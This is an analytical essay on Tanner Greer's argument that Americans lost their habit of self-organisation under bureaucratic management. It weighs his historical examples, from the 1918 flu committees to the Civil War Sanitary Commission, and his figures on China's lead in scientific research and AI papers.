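# Tanner Greer on American state capacity and the ability to compete in technology

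## What does Greer say Americans used to be able to do?

Tanner Greer is an American essayist and analyst of Chinese politics who has written about history, politics and foreign affairs on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, for more than a decade. In much of that writing, he argues that Americans once had an extraordinary ability to organise themselves and to build new institutions when a problem required them. He thinks they have since lost that ability, and he blames life under large public and private bureaucracies.

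Greer's professional work is on China. In *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation*, Greer (2022) announced in November 2022 a research centre that would find and translate Chinese political documents. Its parent, the American Governance Foundation, also publishes the magazine Palladium, which has run several of his essays. He still directed the centre in July 2024, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow* (2024). He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, as deputy director of its China Open Source Observatory, which uses AI to digitise, translate and analyse ten thousand Chinese government texts, according to the council's *CFR Named One of Fast Company's Most Innovative Companies of 2026*.

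Greer's essays on America form a separate series. *Pining for Democracy* (2018) describes the ideal he believes Americans once lived by, and *The Title IX-ification of American Childhood* (2019) traces its disappearance in the way Americans raise their children. *On Cultures That Build* and *We Were Builders Once, and Strong*, both from 2020, discuss the practical consequences. *A School of Strength and Character* (2023) describes the old America most fully. A later essay, *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, discusses the leaders of Silicon Valley.

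In a 2023 guide to the series, Greer writes that America's "institutional capacity" was once very high. He means the ability of a whole society, including its firms, churches and associations, to organise and solve problems. This is broader than state capacity, which is a government's ability to achieve the goals it sets itself. Greer calls the attitude behind institutional capacity self-government. It is a community's confidence that its own members can deal with their shared problems, and will create the necessary institution if none exists. Greer argues that most Americans of the past cared how much control ordinary people had over a school board, and cared little whether it was a public or a private body.

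Greer treats self-government as the opposite of management, by which he means professional bureaucracies that make decisions on other people's behalf. He adapts the idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of America in the 1830s, who described Europeans leaving the condition of their own village to "a powerful stranger called government". Greer changes the last word to "management" because he doubts that government itself is the problem. The federal government is the largest of these bureaucracies, but he also includes global conglomerates and universities. He says Americans once asked how to make a thing happen, and now ask "how do we get management to take our side?"

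### The reply to Andreessen

The first spring of COVID-19 prompted the best known of these essays. On 18 April 2020 the Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*, a call to arms complaining that no Western country, state or city had been ready for the virus (Andreessen, 2020). America was short of tests, masks and ventilators, and New York City was appealing for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. Andreessen saw the same failure in housing, universities, factories and transport. He ruled out a lack of money, since Washington had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks, and a lack of technical competence. He instead blamed inertia, regulatory capture (established firms bending the rules in their own favour) and a lack of desire and will.

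Greer agreed, somewhat against his own instincts. When intelligent people fail, he normally looks for entrenched interests and bad incentives, and several of Andreessen's critics had offered such explanations. He changed his mind because the failure was so widespread. The White House had blundered, and so had federal agencies, state governments, city halls, private companies, the press and the largest voluntary associations. One could explain away any of these failures alone, but he thought that together they needed a national explanation, something that a mayor's staff in New Orleans had in common with officials in Washington. He was "comfortable calling that thing 'culture.'"

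The breadth of the failure shows that something general went wrong, but it doesn't show that culture was the cause. Staff in New Orleans and officials in Washington also shared a body of federal law, a habit of litigation and, in the spring of 2020, a national shortage of tests. Any of these might produce failure in many places at once. To show that culture was the cause, Greer needs a time when Americans faced a similar problem with a different culture, and he finds one in the influenza pandemic of 1918.

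### The committees of 1918

Greer takes his facts from *American Pandemic*, the historian Nancy Bristow's account of how Americans lived through the influenza epidemic. In Illinois, the Council of National Defense, a wartime body, organised an Influenza Commission that brought together state and city health officials, the US Public Health Service, the Red Cross and the military. It met nearly every day until the worst was over. Pennsylvania's health department created nineteen emergency districts and coordinated the work of the State Guard and business, religious and social organisations. In Washington, D.C., a federal medical officer oversaw a central office and four medical districts, with help from the Board of Education, a society of visiting nurses and local churches.

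In the 2023 essay, Greer adds that local leaders organised state and city commissions within days of the first local cases, without a federal order. Clergymen and businessmen sat beside hospital administrators. The founders meant the committees to be temporary, and when the emergency ended, the committees disbanded and their leaders moved on to other work. Greer remarks that a committee founded today will almost certainly outlive its purpose.

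The local leaders involved already had experience with this kind of work, having recently built committees to sell war bonds and rally the home front. The frontier had closed only in 1890, so many Americans in 1918 had themselves set up school boards, sheriff's departments and county governments from scratch. In Greer's account, forming a coalition was their normal way of dealing with a problem.

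Greer writes of 2020 that "we do not have this impulse today," but he gives much less evidence for this than for his claims about the past. He lists the institutions that failed, and he says that private companies managed barely a tenth of the ingenious workarounds their Chinese counterparts devised. But he names no American city whose leaders needed a committee like those of 1918 and could not form one, and he does not look for local groups that did form. His historical examples are also a little less spontaneous than he makes them sound, since a state department drew up Pennsylvania's districts and a federal officer ran Washington's. In Bristow's account, though, everybody else was notably willing to join in.

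A larger difficulty is Bristow's finding that the committees varied widely in how well they prevented disease, and that a poor understanding of the virus hampered all of them. Greer reports this but says the committees' effectiveness is beside the point, because he is describing what Americans did by reflex in a crisis. That is fair if only the reflex is at issue. But he judges 1918 by whether people organised and 2020 by whether the country coped, and a country could do the first without the second. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a habit has faded, but it doesn't show whether the habit saved lives in 1918 or would have saved any in 2020.

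Greer had pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea handled the virus well, to show that democracies could do as well as dictatorships. A reader commenting below the essay also questioned whether those countries (and Singapore) were really full of local initiative, since they seemed to combine nimble elites with a managed population. If that is right, a country can have a great deal of state capacity without much self-government in Greer's sense, at least for fighting an epidemic.

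Greer argues that small committees matter even to someone who wants skyscrapers. He grants that the neighbours who clear a fallen tree from the road do not go on to build the Empire State Building. But he thinks a society produces great builders only when ordinary people are used to building things together, just as it produces a few brilliant poets only when a great many people are writing mediocre verse. He says the same of nineteenth-century inventors, most of whom invented nothing of note. He uses this reasoning to extend his argument from flu committees to firms and machines, and he supports it more with illustrations than with measurement.

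### The Sanitary Commission

Greer's example of organising that plainly changed something is the United States Sanitary Commission, which worked during the Civil War. He tells its story briefly in the 2023 essay and at length in *We Were Builders Once, and Strong*, where he quotes several pages of James McPherson's history *Battle Cry of Freedom*.

On 29 April 1861, seventeen days into the Civil War (Greer says ten), some 3,000 women met at the Cooper Institute in New York. Elizabeth Blackwell, the first American woman to earn a medical degree, had taken the lead in organising it. Soldiers' aid societies had already formed across the North, and the women founded the Women's Central Association for Relief to coordinate them and train nurses.

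The next step required the federal government's approval, so in May a delegation of physicians, all of them men, went to Washington under Henry Bellows, a Unitarian clergyman. The army's surgeon general wanted no interference from civilians, so they appealed to his superiors, the secretary of war and Lincoln. Lincoln thought a civilian auxiliary would be a "fifth wheel to the coach", but on 13 June he signed the order that created the Sanitary Commission. On paper, it could only investigate and advise.

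By 1863 the Commission had 7,000 local chapters. Only the Republican Party and the US Army had more members, Greer says. Volunteers raised money at fairs, sent medicine and nurses to the camps, and fed and lodged soldiers on leave. The Commission's inspectors taught regiments how to drain a camp and where to put the latrines, but many soldiers ignored this advice and suffered for it. The Commission's leaders were also active in politics. Bellows drafted a bill that would let Lincoln promote younger army doctors ahead of more senior ones, and Congress passed it in April 1862. Lincoln then made the Commission's candidate, the thirty-three-year-old William Hammond, surgeon general. After that the army gave the Commission passenger steamers to fit out as hospital ships, and Hammond ordered that women make up at least a third of the nurses in the army's general hospitals. Greer says Congress recognised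 the Commission as a quasi-governmental arm and subsidised it with public funds.

The 2023 essay credits all this to an "undistinguished body" of women, almost none of whom had any qualification beyond small civic and religious duties. It says they believed, correctly, that they could do better than the federal government. In McPherson's account, however, men held the national offices and most of the five hundred paid posts, and well-connected physicians secured access to officials in Washington. The women who founded the local societies had gained experience in campaigns for abolition, temperance and women's rights. That experience supports Greer's argument that practice in small associations prepares people for large ones better than the word "undistinguished" does.

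McPherson's account also gives the government a bigger part, since the Commission did its best work after Lincoln and Congress had overruled the army's medical establishment. Greer acknowledges this in the longer essay, where he credits the federal government with being flexible enough to learn from outsiders and strong enough to defeat the vested interests in its way, which is state capacity in the strict sense. The volunteers knew how to organise, but they worked with a government that knew how to use them, and it is hard to say from this one case how much either would have achieved alone.

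Greer insists that the Commission was exceptional only in its scale. New Yorkers of the same years founded dozens of wartime bodies, among them a society that published more than 900,000 pamphlets for the Union and a Union Defense Committee that raised regiments and sent men south to repair sabotaged railways. Greer is explicit that these examples are all Northern. In his view, the planters of the Tidewater South had a culture of preservation, and the South lost the war partly because it lacked the Northern kind of culture. So when Greer writes that "Americans" could do these things before 1865, he mostly means Yankees. He also quotes McPherson's figure that 93 per cent of 143 important American inventions patented between 1790 and 1860 came from the free states. This is weak evidence about associations, because the free states also had far better schools, which McPherson gives as one reason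 for Northern ingenuity.

### What the old associations had in common

Greer picks out three features of this history that he thinks any future culture of self-government would have to copy. One is an ideal of public brotherhood. He says that rugged communities, not lone frontiersmen, built the country, and that men earned respect by leading and serving those communities. Fraternal orders, and even political parties, bound their members with oaths, parades and elaborate ritual, which reminded them of their duties to one another and to the public.

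The second was formal procedure. Members drafted charters and bylaws, elected officers, took detailed minutes and ran their meetings by manuals such as *Robert's Rules of Order*, which first appeared in 1876. A man who had learned to run a lodge meeting therefore already knew roughly how a town council or a legislature worked. The Modern Woodmen of America, a fraternal order with hundreds of thousands of members, used this as a selling point in 1894. It also helps to explain the committees of 1918, whose members came from different walks of life but already knew the same rules. Greer's counter-example is the New Left of the 1960s, whose radicals hated bureaucracy as much as he does. In his view, they failed to build lasting alternatives because they rejected rules and formality as well as bureaucracy.

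The last feature is hierarchy combined with local autonomy. The great associations were national federations of local chapters. Each chapter raised its own resources and dealt with its own problems, so its leaders seldom had to petition anyone above them, and running a chapter was good training for running the whole association. Greer therefore disagrees with critics of modern life who want everything small, and argues that centralisation rather than hierarchy killed local initiative.

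It is unclear how much these features explain, because Greer finds them in associations that succeeded and does not ask how many others had the same oaths, bylaws and chapters but failed. Associations with these features can also pursue bad ends. Greer conceded in 2018 that self-government "has its terrors", and that the same spirit moved the klansmen who terrorised black families and the mobs who drove his own Mormon ancestors from their homes. He added that skill in self-government also allowed Mormons and black Americans to overcome such treatment.

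Greer names two organisations that still follow the old pattern, the US Marine Corps and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Both are famous for their rigid chains of command, but he says they also give leaders at the lowest level real responsibility and room to make mistakes. The theory is that people learn to run large organisations by first running small ones, where an error does limited damage. When a reader of his 2023 guide objected that he had to show how a large organisation could survive without centralising, Greer gave the same two examples and said the key was to have many small units with wide latitude to make their own decisions.

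The church supports only half of Greer's description. Oman (2023), writing in a law review, calls it "a highly centralized institution", though one whose local congregations depend on volunteer lay clergy under full-time leaders. Ordinary members certainly get practice in running things, but staffing a congregation with volunteers is different from letting it decide for itself, and Greer gives no examples of what local leaders may decide without approval from above. The Marine Corps belongs to the federal government, the largest of the bureaucracies he complains about. If it does train its junior leaders to act on their own, then a big public bureaucracy can preserve the old habits, and Greer has to explain why so many others did not.

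## Why does he think the ability was lost, and does the explanation hold?

Greer argues that Americans learned to organise by organising, so when large bureaucracies took over the problems that ordinary people used to handle, each generation had less experience to pass on. In *Thoughts on "Post Liberalism" (I)*, an essay on The Scholar's Stage, he dates the takeover to the decades between the 1880s and the 1940s. He says the typical man in nineteenth-century Minnesota or California was his own master at work, and he and his wife belonged to half a dozen committees, congregations and societies. By the 1940s the typical man worked for a wage, increasingly under rules written by strangers in a distant boardroom, and a federal apparatus regulated much of what his town had once settled for itself. Greer is not entirely consistent about the dates, since in 2019 he placed the shift to bureaucracies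 in the second half of the twentieth century.

Local associations such as unions, religious boards and bowling clubs declined in number as the bureaucracies grew, and many charities began asking people for money instead of time. This is the best documented step in the account, because Greer can draw on two large works of social science, Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* and Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy*.

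Greer also points to a change in childhood. Children once played out of their parents' sight, made up their own rules and settled their own fights. Now, Greer says, they take a quarrel to the nearest adult and wait for a ruling, so they learn "petition politics" from an early age. He admits that children left to themselves bully each other and are almost never fair, but he thinks they also learn to deal with equals without a referee. He says university reinforces the habit, because students who want something make a fuss until the administration grants it. The observation about children's quarrels comes from Mike Lanza, who had turned his suburban neighbourhood into a place where children play outside and made the remark in passing on a podcast. Greer cites no study of whether supervised children grow into adults who organise less.

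In the last step of Greer's argument, these children grow up to work in government. He imagines a thirty-year-old congressional staffer who spent her youth collecting awards to please admissions committees and has never had to get anything done without permission. In his 2023 guide, he calls bureaucracy a powerful tool for people who already know how to act for themselves. But he argues that life under bureaucracy slowly destroys that knowledge, and later generations inherit it without having learned how to use it.

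This is why he contrasts asking how to make something happen with asking how to get management on one's side. People who ask the second question may be very energetic, but they work on persuading a third party, and Greer thinks the skills this rewards seldom help with practical problems. His favourite example is the difference between the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, though, because the founders of the Sanitary Commission also petitioned Lincoln. They differed in having an organisation ready to do the work once he agreed.

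### School boards as a measure

School boards are Greer's only statistical measure of this loss. In *The Decline of American Democracy (in one Infographic!)*, a short 2017 post, he says he advises friends who live under despotic governments to ignore Washington and go to a school board meeting. He calls the boards "the measure of our republic" because Americans learned self-government there. As districts merge, each board answers to more people, and each parent has less influence.

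In 2019 Greer put the number of school districts at 120,000 in 1940 and 20,000 "today", but the real fall is steeper. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Public school districts and public and private elementary and secondary schools* gives 117,108 districts for 1939–40, and the center counted only 14,859 in 2000–01. The average district grew from a little over 200 pupils around 1930 to more than 3,600 by 2010.

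Greer also exaggerates when he says that many boards now run the education of hundreds of thousands of students. In 2000–01 only 240 districts had at least 25,000 pupils, although those districts taught about a third of the country's schoolchildren. Four in five districts still have fewer than 3,000 pupils, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *School districts*. Thousands of small boards therefore survive, but far fewer families live under one than once did.

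Much of the decline also reflects the closing of one-room schools. The country had 113,600 one-teacher schools in 1939–40, nearly as many as it had districts, so many of the lost boards probably ran a single classroom. Their disappearance still removed many chances to practise, because there were about a hundred thousand of them, each with several seats, and a farmer who chaired one got roughly the experience Greer has in mind. A bigger weakness in the explanation is that a board's size reveals little about its powers. One reader told Greer that his local board controlled 12 per cent of its budget, because state and federal mandates and union contracts fixed the rest. If that is common, members of even a tiny board learn mostly how to comply.

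### The fear of panic

In Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), Greer turns from what management does to people to what managers believe about them. He argues that governments lost valuable time in early 2020 because officials feared public panic more than the virus. After many calls to the city government, hospital managers in Wuhan told nurses not to wear protective clothing in case it caused panic. New York City's health commissioner argued against lockdowns, saying that fear might do more lasting harm than the disease. California officials worried that masks might "add to a climate of alarm".

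Greer traces this belief to the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that a man in a crowd loses his reason and becomes a barbarian. Military theorists between the wars drew on Le Bon when they predicted that bombing would drive Londoners mad within hours, and American civil defence planners took up the idea in the 1950s. But Charles Fritz, who had watched Londoners during the Blitz and worked on the official American survey of the bombing of Germany and Japan, found that many bombed cities had higher morale than unbombed ones. Later research on fires, floods, hurricanes and terrorist attacks found that people mostly warn and rescue one another.

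An epidemic might be different, since a helpful stranger can also be infectious. Greer cites the historian Samuel Cohn, who searched two thousand years of Western records and found only one premodern epidemic, the Black Death, that set off violence. Riots did become common in the nineteenth century, with cholera, smallpox and plague, but Greer says the rioters were resisting the treatment. British India had 63 plague riots between 1896 and 1902, after male doctors burst into homes and officials took the sick away to camps. Greer thinks the myth of panic lasts because it suits leaders. Panic hardly ever happens, so officials can always take credit for preventing it, but anyone can check their record on preventing deaths by counting the dead.

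The case against the myth is strong, but it fits awkwardly with a story of American decline. One of Greer's worst offenders, New York health commissioner Royal Copeland, announced in August 1918 that the city was in no danger from influenza. In October, with some 2,000 new cases a day, he was still denying that it was "stricken". Yet Greer admires America's local committees in that same epidemic. One of his best examples is New York's handling of smallpox in the 1940s, when, by his own dating, management had already won. Officials kept the health system informed of every new case and vaccinated six million people in four weeks.

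Officials in 2020 also had a more ordinary reason for caution, since neither bird flu nor swine flu had turned out as badly as they had warned. Peter Sandman (2020), in *Public Health's Single Biggest COVID-19 Risk Communication Failure*, grants that they feared panic but thinks they were also afraid of looking alarmist a third time. An official who expects to be punished for a false alarm will hesitate to warn the public even if he doesn't expect it to panic.

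### Bureaucracies that build

Greer acknowledges that China seems to contradict his claim that bureaucracy destroys the ability to build, and he answers with history. Imperial officials barely reached the villages, which governed themselves. The Communist Party built the first bureaucracy to reach deep into the countryside in the 1940s and 1950s, but the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution destroyed it. The version the Party rebuilt is highly decentralised, and local units have so much room to experiment that Greer calls them "labs of communism". Control was far tighter in the cities under Mao, where "work units" ran people's lives, but it was largely dismantled in the reform era. A businessman who lived through those years described them to Greer as "anarchic", which Greer thinks meant that they lacked rules. Many of the institutions that now govern China did not exist in 1990.

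Greer expects China's building culture to fade, though if he had to bet, he would give it several more decades. He says China's young urban middle class is as closely managed as America's, and its members may be the Chinese equivalent of the baby boomers, the first American generation to live entirely under management.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it weakens other parts of his argument. The city-dwellers who built the boom had been managed more completely than almost any American, and they started building as soon as the controls relaxed. If the habit can return that fast, Americans may not need generations to relearn it. Greer also says that an absence of rules released this energy, which is what critics of American procedure have been saying. And his account of Wuhan, where hospital managers phoned their superiors for instructions, is hard to reconcile with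 the picture of a nimble local party-state.

Greer credits Taiwan and South Korea, both heavily administered democracies, with handling the virus well, but he offers no comparable history for them. Two of his readers suggested in his defence that these states are young, so the people running them are still close to the generation that set them up. That would fit his theory, but it would also mean that a bureaucracy's age matters more than its size, which Greer has not argued.

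The hardest case for Greer's explanation is America in the 1940s and 1950s, when, he concedes, big companies and government agencies were much better at achieving their goals than their successors are. He also expects a clever critic to ask why people raised in the old order built the new one. He has only tentative answers, and he says the next step in his research is to study those decades. His theory does suggest that the wartime agencies worked well because the men who ran them had grown up before such agencies existed and brought the old habits with them.

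Some evidence for that comes from writers with quite different politics. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, an article in Democracy Journal, Callaci and Vaheesan describe how the New Deal brought electricity to the countryside. About one American farm in ten had power in 1935, and more than nine in ten had it by the mid-1950s. A new federal agency supplied cheap loans and technical advice, but farmers set up their own cooperatives, which built most of the lines. The scheme depended on people who could run a cooperative, as Greer would expect. But a federal bureaucracy also created these local associations by lending to them, in the same decade when he says management triumphed.

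Callaci and Vaheesan also cite a study of the New Deal by Skocpol, the scholar Greer relies on for the decline of associations, and Kenneth Finegold. Skocpol and Finegold argue that the government's farm programme succeeded because it could work through a Department of Agriculture that dated from 1862, while the programme for industry failed because it had no such department behind it. The farm programme's success therefore also depended on people with practice, but those people were bureaucrats.

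### Distrust, procedure and neglect

Greer's rivals mostly write about state capacity alone, but he told one reader that red tape is a "soul sucking experience" whether it comes from a government office or an insurance firm.

In *State Capacity* (2021), a paper for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Brink Lindsey blames distrust of government among both Republicans and progressives. He argues that Republicans taught voters to despise the public sector and then cut its funding. Discretionary domestic spending fell from around 5 per cent of GDP in the late 1970s to around 3 per cent in 2019, and agencies came to rely on outside contractors. Progressives gave government large new duties in the 1960s and 1970s but did not trust officials to carry them out, so they gave citizens ways to object. Lindsey calls the result a "vetocracy". The figures show that spending was squeezed, but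 they cannot show that the squeeze caused any particular failure. His account of the left overlaps with Greer's explanation, because a right to object is a right to petition, and citizens who have many ways to stop a project but few ways to start one will learn to petition.

Francis Fukuyama describes how this reinforces itself, in a passage that National Review's *The Agenda* quotes. He says that distrust of agencies leads people to demand more legal checks on them, and that reforms meant to make government more democratic end up lowering trust in it further. Dan Wang makes the same complaint in his 2025 book *Breakneck*, which contrasts China, an "engineering state", with America, a "lawyerly society" whose elite is better at blocking things than at building them. Like Greer, Wang is interested in what leaders learned when they were young, but he thinks American leaders did master a difficult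 subject, the law.

Callaci and Vaheesan object that the case against procedure rests on anecdote. Its leading example is California's unbuilt high-speed railway, whose failure they attribute mainly to a shortage of money and American inexperience with such projects. They also cite figures on environmental review, the procedure that critics attack most. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that 95 per cent of the federal actions covered by the review law qualified for an exemption and that only 1 per cent needed a full impact statement. But these figures count a minor permit and a major power line as one action each, so the 1 per cent may include many of the projects that people care about.

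The objection applies more strongly to Greer, because the critics of procedure can at least name the statute and the lawsuit that held up a given project. Greer has good data for the decline of associations and usable data for school boards, but he relies on a podcast remark and an imaginary staffer to connect these trends to the failures of 2020. His essays include no case of a real official whose botched decision is traced to a supervised childhood.

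In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) lists fifteen causes of a long decline from a high point around the moon landings. His explanation does not depend on lawsuits or childhoods. One cause is that the population has more than doubled since the 1950s, but the federal civilian workforce has hardly grown since Eisenhower was president. Another is that presidents and members of Congress gain little by investing in administration, because voters seldom reward them for preventing a crisis. Leaders of both parties have also damaged the bureaucracy's reputation. And an agency that one administration guts in a year may take many years to rebuild.

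Sitaraman can also explain parts of the pandemic that Greer attributes to culture or fear. Mask production had largely moved abroad, and American factories could not restart quickly. Sitaraman says officials first told the public not to wear masks in order to save them for health workers.

Sitaraman does not try to explain why companies and voluntary associations failed as well as government. Greer looked to culture only because the failure was so broad, but it may have been that broad only during the pandemic. According to *The state capacity crisis*, published by the Social Science Research Council, America's private sector outperforms the rest of the world while its public services deteriorate. San Franciscans can hail a self-driving taxi, but the streets it drives on have potholes. Greer treats Silicon Valley as an exception because many of its founders were outcasts who spent their youth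 building computers on their own initiative. That may be true of the founders, but it is harder to believe of everyone they hired, and a theory of national culture is much weaker if it has to exempt the country's most successful industry.

### Telling culture from rules

Greer calls the appeal to management "a learned response", and people can learn it for sound reasons. One reader pointed out that a man who takes his own chainsaw to a fallen tree may get a ticket for blocking the street, or a lawsuit if a cyclist skids on the sawdust. If the law punishes people who act for themselves, calling the council is sensible. Trust in government may also be learned from experience. In the Ford School's 2026 panel discussion *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, argued that people's dealings with government shape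 their distrust of it, and that the cure is to govern well. Culture adds something to these explanations only if people keep the habit after the rules that led to it are gone.

One way to test the explanation is to change the rules and keep the same people. Florida did something like this when its governor used emergency powers to build a detention centre in the Everglades within days. Callaci and Vaheesan, who are appalled by the centre, take it as proof that American government can build quickly when it has the will. It counts against the idea that Americans have forgotten how to build, although a prison camp is not a good comparison for a railway. A better test would be to follow ordinary projects after a state exempts them from review and see whether local people start organising new ones or keep waiting for instructions.

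It would also help to compare places that have the same rules but different traditions of self-government. Vermont has the country's strongest tradition of town meetings, according to the political scientist Frank Bryan, whom Greer quotes, and it is subject to the same federal law as other states. If Vermont's towns finish comparable projects no faster than towns elsewhere, a weaker tradition of self-government is probably not what holds the other towns back.

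The two explanations also predict different dates. If upbringing is the cause, government should have performed well until about the 1990s, because the boomers were too young to run much before then. If the rules of the 1960s and 1970s are to blame, it should have faltered soon afterwards, while people born before 1920 were still in charge. Lindsey's list of disasters fits Greer's explanation, since it runs from the Iraq War to COVID-19. But Greer also cites a list of projects that Americans finished unusually fast, compiled by the technology executive Patrick Collison, and most of those date from before 1960. On that evidence, the slowdown began decades before any boomer ran an agency. Collison's list is a selection of favourites, though, and nobody in this argument has yet produced a fair sample.

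## What does this mean for technology policy and AI competition with China?

Greer rarely connects his account of American decline with his work on China. He comes close in *China and the Future of Science*, a speech he gave to a private gathering of American technologists and published in March 2026. He says the Chinese system differs from the American one because it has a "telos", an overriding goal that every part of the party-state is supposed to serve. He thinks all Leninist systems need one, and compares these systems to the bus in the film *Speed*, which will blow up if it slows below fifty miles an hour.

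Under Mao, the Chinese Communist Party's goal was first to seize power and then to wage class struggle. From the 1980s to the 2010s, it was to make China rich. Greer says that under Xi Jinping, the goal is to lead the next industrial revolution. Party thinkers believe that Britain and then America dominated the world because each pioneered an industrial revolution, and that China fell victim to foreign powers because it missed those revolutions.

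Greer and Nancy Yu explained this thinking in *Foreign Policy* in April 2024, when Western economists could not see how science would fix a property slump. As Greer recounts in *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* (2024), they described the strategy as a bet that the world is about to go through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and a second bet that China will lead it. They warned that the Soviet bloc had made similar bets on computers and high-end manufacturing, and lost. In the 2026 speech, Greer says he has no time to discuss whether China's bets will succeed.

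Greer also says very little in the speech about the American side of the contrast. The America he admires in his other essays had no national goal either, yet by his account it pioneered the second industrial revolution. One reader of the speech objected that neither Britain nor America had planned its technological lead. The lack of a goal therefore can't explain by itself why America is losing ground. It might help explain the decline if Americans once relied on local initiative instead of a national goal, and now have neither. Greer does not make this argument in the speech, though it would connect the speech to his other essays.

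### The figures

Greer measures China's progress mainly by counting scientific papers. He begins with a ranking of universities by "high impact" papers, the ones other scientists cite most. He says six of the top ten universities were American in 2005. Now Harvard, in third place, is the only American university in the top ten. Eight of the others are Chinese, and Zhejiang University is first.

These figures come from a centre at Leiden University in the Netherlands that publishes several lists, and Greer seems to have described the wrong one. His footnote cites the number of papers among the 10 per cent most cited, but his order matches Leiden's list by total publications. A New York Times report of January 2026, reprinted by World Trade Scanner as *Chinese Universities Climb Global Research Rankings as U.S. Institutions Lose Ground*, also puts Zhejiang first and Harvard third for output,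 but says Harvard still leads for highly cited papers. Greer also slightly understates the American fall. His footnote names six American universities that have left the top ten, so counting Harvard, which remains, there must once have been seven.

Counting papers favours large universities. Greer acknowledges in the footnote that rankings by proportion are "far friendlier to the United States", but doesn't think this changes his argument. In one such ranking for 2020 to 2023, Rockefeller University came first, with 28.8 per cent of its papers among the world's most-cited tenth, and MIT came second with 23.1 per cent, according to Rockefeller University's *Rockefeller tops an international ranking of research impact*. Proportions can mislead as well, since Shoolini University in India came close behind MIT. The Leiden centre, CWTS (2026), presents both measures together and advises readers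 to consider both.

Chinese universities are improving on both. In *Chinese universities rise rapidly in global research output, says Dutch researcher* (Shao, 2026), Nees Jan van Eck, the centre's head of data science, says that they do not dominate the proportional lists, but that the share of their papers that is highly cited has risen "very steadily".

Greer's second source is the Nature Index, which counts articles in selected high-quality journals (ITIF, *Nine of Top 10 Global Research Universities in China*, 2025). He says that in the 2025 edition, Chinese institutions held all of the top 25 places in chemistry, 19 of the top 20 in geosciences and 18 of the top 25 in physical sciences, while Americans led only in the biosciences. By June 2026, however, China as a country ranked first in biological sciences, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China leads latest Nature Index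 rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026). The United States still leads in health and social sciences, according to Nature Asia.

The two editions are not strictly comparable. In 2026 the index added 17 journals in applied science, a field where Chinese institutions are strongest, and began classifying each article by its own subject instead of by its journal. The Chinese outlet 知识分子 says the expansion favoured China (*浙大登顶，哈佛跌落，自然指数10年榜首首次易主*, 2026).

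The most detailed figures come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks highly cited research in 74 technologies. Greer says that in 66 of them a majority of the leading institutions are Chinese. The institute's own summary, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), says only that China leads in 66 fields and the United States in the other eight. This is a weaker claim, because a country can lead a field without having six of its top ten institutions.

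ASPI does count institutions when it estimates the risk that one country will monopolise a field. A country gets the highest rating if it has at least eight of the top ten institutions and publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest rival. China had that rating in 33 fields at the time of the speech, so Chinese institutions were certainly a majority of the top ten in those fields, and perhaps in many more. By the end of March 2026, China led in 69 fields and had the highest rating in 41, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026). Greer overstated the figure, but he was right that China leads, and its lead is growing.

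He leaves out a finding from the same project that favors the United States. The Strategist traced where the researchers who wrote the most highly cited papers now work and found that the United States employed more of them than any other country.

### From papers to factories

Greer attributes much of China's output to the number of people it trains. He says China produces seven times as many engineering graduates as America each year, five times as many medical and biomedical graduates, and two and a half times as many undergraduates with research experience in AI. It produces almost twice as many doctorates in science and technology, and between a sixth and a fifth of America's graduates in these subjects are Chinese. China has about four times America's population, so it produces fewer of these doctorates per person. But a country that wants to lead the world in many fields at once needs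 a large total number of trained people.

Many Chinese scientists trained in America go home. Greer cites a study in *Science* that found returnees became lead authors on 2.5 times more papers than colleagues who stayed in America. The study examined recruits to a government programme for talented young scientists, so the result may not hold for ordinary returnees. Greer also describes Chinese laboratories with thirty or forty staff and equipment that astonishes foreign visitors. He says local governments that once competed to pave roads now spend on scientific instruments, which fits his view that China still builds because its local units have the freedom to act.

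To show that papers lead to products, Greer gives three examples:

- **Batteries.** Chinese researchers began to dominate the academic work more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80 per cent of the world's battery cells.
- **Robots.** They took the lead in research on factory automation at about the same time, and Chinese firms now buy more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined.
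- **Nuclear reactors.** China has 102 in operation or under construction, compared with fewer than 30 fifteen years ago, and is the only country where the unit cost of a new one has fallen over the past decade.

The battery figure is the best evidence of industrial leadership because it measures what China makes. The robot figure measures purchases by Chinese firms, and a country with so many factories would buy many robots wherever they were made. Greer does not say whether his earlier reactor count also includes reactors under construction. In all three industries, state support could have increased both research and production without one causing the other. Greer also chose three successes. A fair test would count how many of all the fields in which China took an early research lead produced a dominant industry.

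### Does the trend answer the critics?

Greer expects his audience to object that these counts miss classified research and companies' secret work, and that Chinese scientists are under extreme pressure to publish, cheat more and form "citation cartels" to cite one another's papers. He replies that such critics have "lost the thread" and that "history is made by the trend-line." People make the same mistake with AI, he says, when they catalogue the flaws of each new model and overlook how much better it is than the models of four years ago.

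This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fixed share of Chinese papers is worthless, because the number of good ones must still have multiplied. It is weaker if the distortion has also grown. Mark Neijssel of the Leiden centre told the Times that Chinese researchers are putting more emphasis on English-language journals, which scientists elsewhere read and cite more. Part of the rise may therefore come from researchers moving existing work to journals that count for more. The World Trade Scanner reprint also mentions a study suggesting that Chinese researchers have raised their citation rankings by citing one another more than Western researchers do.

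A trend in published papers isn't evidence against the objection about companies. If American research moves from universities into firms that publish little, America's share of papers will fall even while its technology improves.

This matters most in AI. ASPI gave China its highest monopoly rating for research in generative AI in 2025. In the March 2026 update, The Strategist reported that China had also overtaken the United States in natural language processing and gained the highest rating in machine learning. Yet at the end of 2026 the strongest public AI models are American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, so judging the two countries' AI by their papers would have put them in the wrong order.

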